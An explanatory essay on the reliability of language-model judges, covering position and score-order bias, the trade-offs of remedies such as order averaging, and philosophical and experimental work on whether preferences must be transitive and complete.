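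Zhang and colleagues compared three judges on pairs of news summaries at temperature zero, and all three favoured the second slot. Their estimates imply that, ignoring ties, Claude Haiku 4.5 would pick the second of two equally good summaries about 99% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 76% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 55%, though the DeepSeek estimate is compatible with no preference for either slot. In the raw counts, when a judge picked the same slot in both orders, it was the second slot in 794 of 795 cases for Haiku, 273 of 300 for GPT-4o-mini and 68 of 106 for DeepSeek. Haiku also had one of the five highest reversal rates on Chatbot Arena prompts among the 21 judges that Cai and colleagues tested. The order effect varied in size and direction across those 21 judges, so there is no general rule that models favour the first answer.

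*JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) replicated seven political science studies and found much lower reversal rates. Its main judge, JEV, is a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of options instead of writing text. JEV reversed on 8.8% of pairs when it judged which of two survey answers showed more knowledge of interest rates, and on 8.5% when it judged which expressed more uncertainty about a breach of the US debt ceiling. Repeating an identical request in the interest-rate study changed the winner only 1.4% of the time, so most of the reversals there were due to order. JEV leaned towards the second slot by 3.6 percentage points on interest rates and had almost no lean on the debt ceiling. Another judge, GPT-6 Luna, also seemed to lean differently depending on the task. It chose the first survey answer more often than human raters did, but when it judged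 which of two political parties was further right, it chose the second more often than expert placements implied.

Pointwise judging, which scores each answer separately, removes the effect of answer order, but the order in which the rubric lists the possible scores can affect the result. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested this by rotating the list so that each score appeared equally often in each position. On a five-point scale, a judge unaffected by the order would pick each position 20% of the time. When scoring summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position, picking it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. Across six judges, reordering the scores changed which answer ranked first on 15–41% of prompts. When a prompt asked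 for scores on several criteria at once, the order of the criteria also affected the scores.

### Why the rates differ

Close pairs account for much of the difference. In the model with an order term, swapping the answers changes the likelier winner only if the score gap is smaller than the lean $b$. With $b=1$ and a gap of 0.4, A's chance of winning falls from 80% to 35% when A moves from first to second. With a gap of 3, it falls only from 98% to 88%.

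JEV's results fit this pattern. On the interest-rate answers, it reversed on 37% of the pairs where it gave its choice a probability below 50% (possible because "equal" was also an option), and on none of the 12,103 pairs where that probability was above 95%. The least certain fifth of the pairs contained more than four-fifths of the reversals. A judge will therefore look more stable on a test set with many lopsided pairs than on one with many close contests. The four-family panel probably had more close contests, since two human annotators gave the same label on only 266 of 400 pairs from it.

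*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* found more position bias on open-ended questions, such as writing tasks, than on mathematics and coding. Judges were more confident on mathematics and coding but often wrong, so a low reversal rate there did not mean the verdicts were accurate.

The prompt affects the reversal rate through its criterion and the verdicts it allows. If a judge considers two answers equal but has to name a winner, and always picks the first slot, it reverses on every such pair even though it has no mistaken view of their quality. If the prompt allows ties, the reversal rate depends on how often the judge declares one. Among the judges that Cai and colleagues kept, tie rates on one benchmark ranged from 0.4% to 24.7%. A judge that called everything a tie would never reverse, so a reversal rate means little without the tie rate.

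### When order carries information

Sometimes order is part of what the judge has to evaluate. Someone whose bread turned out dense might do better to read the brief answer A first and then the thorough answer B. If they read B first, A would add little. A judge can prefer A-then-B to B-then-A without violating order invariance, because the options are now the two sequences. The axiom still requires that the verdict not depend on which sequence the judge reads first.

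Order can also be evidence of quality. If a search engine has sorted the answers by quality, a judge that knows this can count first place in an answer's favor. Doing so is a mistake if the order is random. It is also a mistake if the judge's job is to check the search engine, because the engine's ranking would then count twice.

The survey about reporters is a harder case, since a value does seem to explain the effect. People who had just said that Communist countries should admit American reporters may have felt that fairness required the same in return. But fairness is equally relevant when the questions come in the other order. The earlier question probably reminded people of a consideration they would otherwise have overlooked, and an ideal judge would consider fairness in either order.

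A judge that forecasts human choices must account for the readers' own tendency to favor an answer because of its position. That tendency depends on the order in which the readers will see the answers, which the prompt can state. The order in which the judge sees them is still irrelevant, so none of these cases justifies a preference that comes from arbitrary display order.

### Remedies and their costs

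The most common remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and average the results, which doubles the number of calls. If the judge only names a winner, averaging gives a tie whenever the two orders disagree. Averaging probabilities keeps more information. If a judge gives answer A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and a 40% chance when it comes second, its verdicts disagree, but the average of 65% still favours A.

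Averaging does not recover the preferences the judge would have had without the lean. Cai and colleagues show that averaged win rates generally do not fit a Bradley–Terry model, even if the judge's underlying preferences do. Take $b=2$ and three answers with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Without the lean, each answer would beat the next 73% of the time, but after averaging it does so only 61% of the time. Given that 61%, a Bradley–Terry model would predict that the best answer beats the worst 71% of the time, but the averaged rate is 74%. Averaging still ranks the answers correctly here, but it distorts the gaps between them.

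Averaging over both orders can also make a judge's stated confidence less accurate. On 243 pairs of survey answers with human judgments, Denney and DiGiuseppe measured calibration error, the typical gap between a model's stated probability and how often human raters agreed with it. Averaging reduced it from 0.145 to 0.114 for GPT-6 Luna, but raised it from 0.071 to 0.109 for JEV and from 0.011 to 0.049 for Qwen3.8-27B. This is probably because averaging pulls probabilities towards 50%, which helps an overconfident judge but harms a well-calibrated one.

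Declaring a tie when the two orders produce different winners can also discard a real but weak preference. When Awuni and colleagues measured whether judges favour answers from their own model family, the effect was 6.7 percentage points across all pairs and 21.1 points among pairs with the same winner in both orders. Pairs whose winner changed with the order contributed nothing to the measured preference. Awuni and colleagues caution that the larger figure is not a corrected estimate, since the stable pairs are a selected group.

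Whether an added tie is a loss depends on the pair. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, studied this using a different bias, a preference for answers that display citations. They told GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash, with increasing strictness, to ignore citation formatting. A tie was correct for answers with the same content, and reasonable for pairs so close that human annotators rarely agreed on a winner. The researchers also built 100 pairs in which both answers were correct but one left out a step of the supporting evidence. Both annotators preferred the complete answer in 91 of these, yet stricter instructions led the judges to call some of them ties. Accuracy on pairs with one plainly wrong answer stayed at 93% or more, so a test using only those pairs would have missed the loss.

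A developer could run the same check on remedies for order effects by applying the tie rule to pairs with a known, moderate difference in quality and counting how many become ties. Losing these distinctions matters most in best-of-$n$ selection, which needs a single winner.

Random order needs no extra calls. Over many comparisons, each model's answers appear in each slot about equally often, so the lean gives no model a systematic advantage. The expected win rate is the same as with averaging, and the gaps are distorted in the same way. Each verdict is still biased, so random order suits leaderboards better than selection. It also works for the scores in a rubric. Xu and colleagues gave judges ten orderings per answer and found that random orderings did about as well as a perfectly balanced set. Agreement with human ratings improved mainly for strongly biased judges. Among the judges that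 benefited, three orderings gave about two-thirds of the improvement and five gave about 85%.

Estimating the lean statistically can avoid most of the duplicate calls. Cai and colleagues kept all of the judgments in one order and only 5% of the swapped copies. A model that ignored order became markedly worse at predicting human votes, while their models with an order term remained stable. This requires the extra assumption that each judge has one constant lean. When they let the lean vary widely from pair to pair in simulations, the prediction error more than doubled, though it stayed below that of a version without the order term. The method corrects scores, so a system that needs a verdict on a single new pair still has to apply the estimated lean to it.

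In principle, the method can work without any swapped pairs. Suppose A always appears before B, B before C, and C before A. The log-odds that the first answer wins are $u_A-u_B+b$, $u_B-u_C+b$ and $u_C-u_A+b$. Adding these cancels the scores and leaves $3b$. But this calculation assumes that the judge's preferences fit a single list of scores. An unbiased judge that really preferred A to B, B to C and C to A could produce the same verdicts. Swapping the pairs would distinguish the two explanations, because the cycle would reverse if it came from a lean toward one position but not if it came from real preferences.

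## Must a judge's preferences be transitive and complete?

If a judge's verdicts still form a cycle after many reruns in both orders, neither noise nor position bias explains it. The judge may even have a good reason for each verdict. Take three new answers, A, B and C, to a question about a medicine, and a judge that ranks them on three criteria:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
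| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

Suppose a judge compares answers on accuracy, brevity and clarity, and prefers whichever is ahead on at least two. If A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity, the judge's preferences form a cycle. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) cites a 1954 example of this kind by Kenneth May and notes that majority votes among people can cycle in the same way.

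The cycle appears because the judge counts how many criteria each answer wins on and ignores the margins. Scoring each answer on every criterion and comparing the totals would remove the cycle, but the judge would need to know how much clarity makes up for a given loss of accuracy. Without knowing that, it could only give points for rank on each criterion. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, all three answers would tie at six. The judge could also remove the cycle by comparing accuracy first and using the other criteria only to break ties, but it would then ignore clarity and brevity in all three comparisons.

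### The money-pump argument

The best-known argument against cyclic preferences is that they can lead someone to pay for a thing they could have kept for free. Let A− be a slightly worse copy of A, with one small error and a muddled extra sentence. A beats A− on all three criteria, but A− is still more accurate and shorter than B, so it beats B. Suppose a person with the judge's preferences owns A. A trader offers them C for A, then B for C, then A− for B. They accept each trade and end up with A−, a worse version of what they started with. In the usual telling, A− is A minus a small payment, and the trader can repeat the trades.

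This version fails against someone who knows all three offers in advance and works backwards from the last one. They would trade B for A−, so trading C for B would leave them with A−. Since they prefer C to A−, they make the first trade and stop at C, having lost nothing.

Gustafsson therefore uses a version that also works on people with foresight. The person again owns A, and the trader makes up to three offers, stopping as soon as they accept one:

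1. Swap A for A−.
2. If they refuse, swap A for B.
3. If they refuse again, swap A for C.

At the third offer, they would take C. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave them with C, so they would take B instead. Refusing the first would then leave them with B, so they take A−, even though they could have kept A by refusing all three offers.

The argument needs several assumptions. The person must prefer A to B by enough to accept some small loss, so they cannot escape the argument by refusing to pay. They must choose rationally and expect to continue doing so, at least at every point they can reach without an irrational choice. Only outcomes still within reach may affect a choice. Knowingly paying for what you could keep for free must be irrational. Preferences must also count as irrational if they would force such a payment in even one possible situation, however unlikely. Gustafsson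 does not claim that such traders exist or that people with cyclic preferences usually lose money.

Defenders of "resolute choice" reject the assumption about outcomes still within reach. A resolute person decides at the start to refuse every offer and then does so. Gustafsson objects that at the third offer this person would have to keep A while preferring C. If the plan has changed their preferences and they now prefer A, they escaped exploitation by giving up their cyclic preferences, which supports the argument against having such preferences. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), agrees that rationality does not require resoluteness, but questions whether being open to exploitation proves that someone is irrational.

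Gustafsson extends the argument to ties. Suppose a judge prefers A to B but ties both with C. Let A− again be a flawed copy of A that still beats B, and suppose any flaw is enough to break a tie. Then C beats A−, because C tied with A. A copy of C with a small enough flaw, C−, also beats A−. B beats C−, because B tied with C. The judge therefore prefers B to C−, C− to A−, and A− to B, which is a cycle without ties. This derivation fails if the judge uses "tie" to mean "too close to call", since a small flaw may not change that verdict.

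### Does the argument apply to a judge?

A judge owns nothing and makes no trades. Someone else decides what to do with its verdicts, so a cycle among them does no harm until a system acts on them in sequence.

Many systems could follow a judge's cyclic preferences to a worse outcome. For example, a program might try to improve a draft by replacing it whenever the judge prefers a new one. If the judge prefers C to A, B to C, and A− to B, the program could start with A and end with A−. This is the original money pump without a trader, and foresight offers no protection because the program considers one replacement at a time. The user gets a worse answer than the first draft, and the developer has paid for three calls to the judge.

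Knockout tournaments have a similar problem. When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the answer that sits out the first round always wins. For example, if A and B meet first, A wins and then loses to C. Whoever sets the schedule can therefore choose the winner. Even A− can win if it enters last, after C has beaten A and B has beaten C. Drawing the schedule at random prevents this manipulation but leaves the winner to chance.

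Rubinstein and Segal (2012), in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, discuss an argument for transitivity that involves no trades. Someone with cyclic preferences over A, B and C who has to choose one of the three will prefer another option whatever they pick. This applies directly to best-of-$n$ selection, where the judge has to return one answer. The argument gives no reason to require transitivity of a judge that predicts majority preferences, because those can cycle.

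The argument is also weaker against a judge that varies at random. Suppose the medicine judge uses one criterion per comparison and draws it afresh each time. A then beats B two-thirds of the time, as B does C and C does A. The chance of a cycle in either direction is

$$\left(\tfrac23\right)^3+\left(\tfrac13\right)^3=\tfrac13.$$

Rubinstein and Segal prove that no mixture of rankings of three options can produce cycles more than a third of the time. A judge that switches criteria at random will therefore look consistent on at least two-thirds of triples. Both warn that a low rate of cycles does not prove that someone's ranking is stable. Longer lists are a better test, because if the options are evenly matched, a cycle somewhere in the list becomes almost certain as the list grows.

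### Can "better than" itself fail to be transitive?

The discussion so far treats the cycle as a defect in how the judge combines its criteria. Some philosophers think that A can really be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. If they are right, a perfectly accurate judge would sometimes have to produce a cycle.

Rachels (1998) argues against transitivity with a series of pains, one version of which Carlson quotes in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*. The first case is a year of excruciating agony, the second is 100 years of slightly less intense pain, the third is 10,000 years of slightly less intense pain again, and so on to the 26th, which is $10^{50}$ years of mild pain. Each case seems worse than the one before, because the pain is barely weaker and lasts a hundred times as long. If "worse than" is transitive, the mild pain must be worse than the year of agony. Rachels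 thinks the agony is worse, and concludes that transitivity is false.

A judge could face a similar series of answers, each slightly less accurate than the one before but with far more useful detail. It might prefer every answer to the one before it, yet prefer the first, which is short and correct, to the last, which is long and mostly wrong.

Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good*, distinguishes two views of what makes an outcome good. On the Internal Aspects View, an outcome's goodness depends only on its own features. Each outcome then has a fixed degree of goodness, and "better than" is transitive because "has a higher degree of goodness than" is transitive. On the Essentially Comparative View, the factors that matter can depend on what you are comparing the outcome with. Duration might decide between two neighbouring pains in the series, while intensity decides between agony and mild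 pain. The judge of the three bread answers cycled in this way, using a different factor for each comparison. The medicine judge applies the same three criteria every time, so we can explain its cycle without the Essentially Comparative View.

Pointwise judging scores each answer on its own, so it assumes the Internal Aspects View. Pairwise judging is compatible with both that view and Temkin's Essentially Comparative View. If the Essentially Comparative View is right about some kinds of answer, a pointwise judge cannot represent how they compare.

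The philosopher John Broome replies in *Weighing Lives* (2004) that transitivity is part of what a comparative means. If Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Cal, then Ann is taller than Cal because of what "taller" means, and Broome holds that "better" works the same way. If he is right, at least one judgment about the pains is mistaken, and it may well be one that involves $10^{50}$ years, a length of time nobody can imagine.

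On Broome's view, the medicine judge can report without contradiction that A beats B on most criteria, B beats C and C beats A, because "beats" is not a comparative. Rock, paper and scissors beat one another in a cycle too. The judge contradicts itself only if it adds that the winner of each pair is the better answer. This distinction is a good reason not to read every pairwise verdict as a claim about overall quality. It is less helpful to someone who has to choose, because it does not tell them which verdict to give up. Someone who shares Temkin's view could also accept Broome's point about the word "better" and still hold that our reasons for choosing form a cycle.

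Another way to keep transitivity is to give up completeness. Perhaps the series contains two adjacent pains where neither is worse than the other, yet they are not equally bad. The chain of comparisons from agony to mild pain would then break at that pair.

### Ties and gaps

When someone neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them, Gustafsson calls this a preferential gap. The small-improvement argument distinguishes such a gap from a tie. Gustafsson (2016), in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, discusses someone comparing a career as a clarinettist with a career in law. Suppose neither seems better, and the lawyer's salary then rises slightly. The law career is now better than it was, but it may still not seem better than the clarinet career. If the two careers had been exactly equal, the raise would have made the law career better, so they were not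 equal. Similarly, Savage's child could not choose between a bicycle and a pony, and still could not when a bell was added to the bicycle.

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, rejects the argument that everyone's preferences must be complete because everyone has to choose something. Someone who has to take either a Fabergé egg or a long-lost wedding album will take one, but the choice may be arbitrary. They may lack a preference without being indifferent. If someone is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to one pot makes them prefer it, but adding a dollar to the egg or the album may not create a preference.

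A developer can run this test on a judge that ties the thorough and the tailored bread answers. The developer corrects a small mistake in the thorough answer, checks that the judge prefers the corrected copy to the original, and then has the judge compare the corrected copy with the tailored answer. A judge that was indifferent will now prefer the corrected copy, while a judge with a gap may still have no preference. The check against the original is needed because an indifferent judge that overlooked the correction would also leave its verdict unchanged.

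Philosophers disagree about what a gap is. According to Gustafsson, the career example has two standard interpretations. One is that a rational person's preferences can be incomplete, and the other is that they can be indeterminate, so that it is unsettled which career the person prefers.

In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Ruth Chang proposes that two things can also be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable although neither is better and they are not equal. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Mozart is clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor, so those two are comparable. A series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, could lead from the bad sculptor to Michelangelo. Chang argues that one such small improvement cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. Critics object that many small steps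 can add up to a difference in kind, just as a heap of sand eventually stops being a heap if grains are removed one at a time.

### Can a money pump establish completeness?

Thornley credits the simplest money pump against gaps to Chang. Suppose someone prefers A to A− but has a gap between B and each of them. They start with A and can trade it for B, then trade B for A−. Neither trade goes against their preferences, but making both leaves them with A− when they could have kept A. However, their preferences don't require them to make both trades, so they can avoid the loss by keeping A or stopping at B.

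Gustafsson builds a stronger version for cautious people, who will not risk a worse outcome when there is no chance of one they prefer. The person owns A. Let A−− be a slightly worse copy of A−, and B− a slightly worse copy of B, and suppose the person has a gap between every version of A and every version of B. The trader makes up to four offers, again stopping once the person accepts:

1. Swap A for A−.
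2. If they refuse, swap A for A−−.
3. If they refuse again, swap A for B.
4. If they refuse again, swap A for B−.

At the fourth offer, they might keep A or take B−. If they refuse B at the third offer, they therefore risk getting B− and can't get anything they prefer to B, so they would take B. At the second offer, they might then take A−− or wait for B. If they refuse A− at the first offer, they therefore risk getting A−− and can't get anything they prefer to A−. So they take A− at the first offer, although they could have kept A.

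Thornley responds with a rule that forbids choosing any option that is worse, by your own preferences, than one you have already turned down. It stops the person from taking A−− after refusing A−, or B− after refusing B, so they can safely refuse all four offers and keep A. Thornley argues that the rule protects against every money pump for completeness and never requires people with foresight and transitive strict preferences to act against those preferences. If the rule forbids an option because it is worse than a rejected one, then by transitivity anything worse than the forbidden option is also worse than the rejected one. The rule therefore forbids that too, so it never pushes anyone from a forbidden option to a worse one.

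Gustafsson rejects a similar approach as a requirement of rationality. By the fourth offer, B is no longer available, so he sees no reason why having refused it should rule out B−. As with resolute choice, the dispute is over whether options that are no longer available can matter. But Thornley's rule is less demanding than resolute choice is for someone with cyclic preferences, because it only settles choices that the person's preferences leave open.

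Thornley and Gustafsson also address different questions. Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, while Thornley disputes a claim common in writing on AI safety, that "coherence theorems" show that any advanced AI will maximise expected utility or else follow a strategy that is worse by its own standards. He argues that no such theorem exists. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, establishes that preferences fit expected utility theory if and only if they satisfy four axioms, but not that violating the axioms leads to losses. Money-pump arguments do link violations to losses, but they need extra assumptions, and Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume the fourth, completeness. Even if Gustafsson is right about rationality, a designer could build Thornley's rule into a machine.

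Critics reply that the rule restores completeness in practice. Once the agent has given up A for B, it refuses A− every time, just as it would if it preferred B to A−. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable incomplete preferences*, proves that a related rule protects agents from sure losses and from missing sure gains, and denies that such agents behave as if their preferences were complete. An agent with a gap between A and B may choose either, as an indifferent agent may, but the indifferent agent would always choose an improved B over A, while the agent with a gap might still choose A. In the discussion of the post, a critic objects that once the agent has settled on a plan, it acts as if its preferences were complete, and that its actual behaviour is what matters for safety. Petersen replies that the same agent might choose differently next time, so one plan does not reveal a complete ranking.

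Gaps may cause another problem when outcomes are uncertain. *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* argues that any plausible decision theory that allows gaps will violate transitivity if it obeys the principle that you should not prefer one option to another that never does worse. It also argues that the money pump for transitivity is more serious than the one for completeness. This seems right for judges, because a cycle can lead a system to a worse answer even if it follows the judge's preferences at every step, while a gap does so only if the system fills it carelessly.

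### When a judge can report "not comparable"

A judge with incomplete preferences needs four possible verdicts on a pair: A is better, B is better, they are tied, or they are not comparable. Merging the last two would lose information. A leaderboard can count a tie as half a win for each side because a tie is evidence that the two are equally good. Counting a "not comparable" verdict the same way would pull their scores together without that evidence. It would be better to leave the pair out or publish a separate ranking for each criterion. If the judge finds two answers tied, the system can send either one. If the judge cannot compare them, the system might ask the user what matters most.

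The medicine judge could use this option to remove its cycle. Suppose it calls one answer better only if that answer is ahead on every criterion, and otherwise reports "not comparable". It then ranks A above A− and reports every other pair as not comparable. These verdicts are transitive, because if one answer is ahead of a second on every criterion, and the second is ahead of a third on every criterion, the first is also ahead of the third on every criterion. For best-of-$n$ selection, the judge can discard A− and return A, B and C as acceptable choices.

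A knockout could still end with a worse version of an answer it rejected if it chose arbitrarily between answers the judge doesn't rank. It might pick C over A, then B over C, then A− over B, even though A is better than A−. Thornley's rule would prevent this, but the system would have to keep a record that it had rejected A. Comparing all the answers before discarding any is simpler.

Letting a judge answer "not comparable" might also reduce order effects. *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects* (2022) argues that the rule that descriptions shouldn't change preferences presupposes completeness, and that framing effects can be rational when preferences are incomplete. A judge that can't compare two answers but has to name a winner may choose based on the wording of the prompt or the position of the answers. If it could report that the answers are not comparable, it could give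 the same verdict in both orders.

As with ties, a judge could look consistent by reporting "not comparable" for every pair. A developer should therefore track how often the judge gives this verdict and include pairs in which one answer is plainly better. The developer can then use the small-improvement test to check whether the judge distinguishes incomparable pairs from ties.

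## Are people's preferences transitive?

A majority's preferences can form a cycle even if every reader's preferences are transitive. Since the 1950s, psychologists and economists have tested whether individuals' preferences also form cycles, mostly using choices between gambles, and they still disagree.

In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) argued that in many economic situations no utility function fits people's preferences, even approximately. He asked 62 students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. The partners differed in intelligence, looks and wealth, and each was ahead of one rival on two of the three traits. Seventeen students chose in the same cycle, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

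May's result is weaker evidence against transitivity than it looks. Of the 62 students, 39 preferred the first partner to the second, 57 preferred the second to the third, and 33 preferred the third to the first. If every student had answered each question independently and at random at those rates, about 19 would have produced May's cycle and about one the reverse, which is close to what he found.

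### Tversky's gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) asked people to choose between pairs of gambles drawn from a set of five, and repeated each pair many times with the same people. The first gamble offered 7 chances in 24 of winning $5. Each later gamble added one chance in 24 and took 25 cents off the prize, so the last offered 11 chances in 24 of winning $4. Each gamble was shown on a card that gave the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in chance hard to see. Tversky expected some people to ignore these small differences and choose the bigger prize, but to choose the better chance when the gambles were several steps apart.

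He called this rule a lexicographic semiorder. A judge might follow it by choosing the shorter of two answers when their accuracy scores are within three points of each other, and the more accurate one otherwise. Suppose answers A, B and C score 80, 82 and 84, and A is the shortest and C the longest. The judge prefers A to B and B to C because they are shorter, but C to A because it scores four points higher. Each choice is sensible if small differences in the scores are unreliable, yet the preferences form a cycle.

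Tversky screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight whose initial choices leaned towards a cycle. Over five weekly sessions, these eight chose between each pair of gambles 20 times. Six students' majority choices formed cycles, and five of these violations of transitivity were statistically significant in Tversky's test. One student chose each gamble over the next 75–85% of the time, but chose the last over the first 85% of the time.

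In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants described by their intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky again kept only the students who seemed likely to cycle, 15 out of 36, and set the applicants' scores based on how large a difference each student tended to ignore. About 31% of the triples were cyclic, compared with the 20% he would have expected from noise alone.

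Ignoring small differences isn't the only way to produce a cycle. Tversky also considered people who compare two options one attribute at a time and add up the differences. They prefer $x$ to $y$ if

$$\sum_i \phi_i\big(u_i(x)-u_i(y)\big)>0,$$

where $u_i$ is the value of an option on attribute $i$, and $\phi_i$ is the weight they give to a difference of that size. He proved that with three or more attributes, such preferences are sure to be transitive only if every $\phi_i$ is linear, so that a difference twice as large counts exactly twice as much. The medicine judge, which counts every lead equally, is an extreme case of breaking this condition. *Violations of transitive preference* (2024) notes that both accounts can explain the cycles in people's choices, so a cycle doesn't prove that someone ignored information.

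### How a test can find false cycles

Suppose someone has no preference among Tversky's five gambles and tosses a coin every time. After 20 choices on each pair, one gamble in the pair will usually be ahead. The ten pairs can produce 1,024 different sets of majorities, but only 120 match a ranking. Ignoring ties, this person's majority choices will therefore contain a cycle 88% of the time. Experiments that force a choice make the problem worse because people can't report indifference.

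A significance test should protect against this, but Tversky's used the wrong reference distribution. In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed his data with the right one and found only one significant violation. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) counted 110 later studies that still cited Tversky as showing that people violate transitivity or rational choice theory.

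They also criticise the common practice of counting cycles. A person's preferences among 102 numbered items might follow the numbers except on one pair. The preferences contain one three-item cycle if the items in that pair are two places apart, but 100 if they are at opposite ends of the list.

Their main objection is that one person's majority choices can cycle, like those of the five readers of the bread answers, if the person switches between transitive rankings. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested whether a mixture of rankings could explain people's choices. For any three options, a mixture requires

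$$P(A,B)+P(B,C)+P(C,A)\le 2,$$

which is the limit on mixtures from earlier in another form. With five options there are 20 such conditions, and together they are a complete test. The Harvard student who chose the last gamble over the first 85% of the time also chose the first over the fourth 45% of the time and the fourth over the last 85% of the time. These rates add up to 2.15, which is over the limit. But each rate comes from only 20 choices, and if the student's true rates did fit a mixture, chance alone would produce a departure this large about a third of the time.

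Little of the earlier evidence against transitivity held up under this test. Only one of Tversky's eight students failed it significantly. Four of 107 sets of group data from other studies also failed, about as many as chance would produce. Regenwetter and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 18 unscreened students, using an updated version of Tversky's gambles and two new sets. Each student chose 20 times between the gambles in every pair. One student failed the test significantly, on two of the three sets.

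However, *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) shows that people with intransitive preferences can pass this test and people with transitive preferences can fail it. Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A a third of the time, has the reverse preferences another third, and ranks the options A-B-C the rest of the time. They would choose A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and A over C. They would pass the test easily, although their preferences are cyclic two-thirds of the time. Conversely, someone with one fixed ranking can fail the test by making many more mistakes on one pair than on the others.

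### Lotteries built to cycle

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries that work like Efron's dice. One of their sets had three lotteries, each with three equally likely outcomes:

- X pays £15, £15 or £3.
- Y pays £10 whatever happens.
- Z pays £27, £5 or £5.

Lottery X pays more than lottery Y two times in three, Y pays more than lottery Z two times in three, and Z pays more than X five times in nine. Anyone who always chooses whichever lottery is more likely to pay more will therefore have cyclic preferences.

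A hundred students at the University of Warwick judged 11 such triples twice. Excluding a control triple, 26.5% of their sets of three choices were cycles. On the triple above, about 60% were. A rate this high is hard to explain as noise. Rubinstein and Segal's limit on the rate of cycles from a mixture of rankings is a third. Someone with a fixed ranking who errs on no more than half of the choices for any pair can cycle at most half the time. They reach that rate only if they guess on one pair and never err on the other two.

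Most of the cycles ran opposite to the direction the design suggests, with people preferring Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z. Choosing the option more likely to win can't explain these cycles. They weren't just mistakes either, because when students gave the same three answers both times, 32% of those repeated patterns were cycles, a higher share than among all the answers.

Butler and Pogrebna ran only two rounds, so they could not tell whether a few people always cycled or many did occasionally. Birnbaum took the four triples that had produced the most cycles and had each student judge every pair 60 times, twice in each of 30 short sessions. He assumed that people might change their preferences between sessions but not within one, so if a student answered the same question differently in one session, one of the answers was an error. The share of changed answers then gives the error rate, by the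 same formula as for an unbiased judge in the swap test. This let Birnbaum estimate how often each student's underlying preferences were cyclic.

Seven of the 22 students he analysed had cyclic preferences significantly often on at least some of the triples. An estimated 95% of the time, one of them preferred whichever lottery in each pair was more likely to win, which produces a cycle. Another student's answers were mostly transitive at first, but perfectly cyclic on all four triples in the last eight sessions. This student's overall choice rates would have passed Regenwetter and colleagues' test, though they fitted Birnbaum's error model poorly.

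The replication confirmed that some people have cyclic preferences, but it found them less often. Birnbaum estimated that 14% of his students' underlying preferences on these triples were cyclic, compared with 44% for Butler and Pogrebna's students. On the triple above, the more common of the two cycles fell from 51% to 2%.

### What response times add

People take longer over close calls and make more mistakes on them. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, use this to separate preference from noise. Let $F_A(t)$ be the share of a person's choices of A that took no longer than $t$ seconds, and $F_B(t)$ the same for B. They prove that the person prefers A, whatever the form of the noise, if

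$$P(A,B)\,F_A(t)\ \ge\ P(B,A)\,F_B(t)\quad\text{for every } t,$$

with a strict inequality for some $t$. In other words, whatever deadline you set, the person must have chosen A at least as often as B by then.

This condition can rule out a mixture of rankings. Suppose a person switches between the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, with equal steps between neighbours. A beats B by one step in two of the rankings but loses by two steps in the third, so the person chooses B less often than A, but more quickly. By a short enough deadline, the person will have chosen B more often than A, and the condition fails. If the condition holds for every pair in a cycle, a mixture of this kind cannot have caused the cycle.

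Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two earlier experiments with lotteries. In one, 60 people made 960 choices each. In the other, 30 people in a brain scanner chose between each pair of five lotteries 20 times. One person in the scanner experiment had majorities of 55%, 80% and 60% that formed a cycle, but the response times didn't confirm the last preference. Another had majorities of 65%, 90% and 60%, and the response times confirmed all three.

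The method could establish every preference in only 21% of the possible cycles in the larger experiment and 54% in the smaller one. Of these, an average of 19% in the larger experiment and 14% in the smaller one were real cycles by this standard. In the most common kind, people repeatedly accepted a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning, then went back to the first gamble, accepting a much worse chance for a much larger prize. Tversky's students cycled the other way, choosing the larger prize when the gambles were similar and the better chance when they were very different.

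Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call their evidence conclusive, which seems too strong. Their theorem applies to a person's true choice rates and response times, but an experiment can only estimate these. The 60% majority in the confirmed cycle was 12 choices out of 20, and a fair coin tossed 20 times lands heads at least 12 times about a quarter of the time. The argument against mixtures also assumes that people choose faster when their preference is stronger, whichever ranking they are using. Still, anyone who attributes all these cycles to noise now has to explain why so many of the choices in them were fast.

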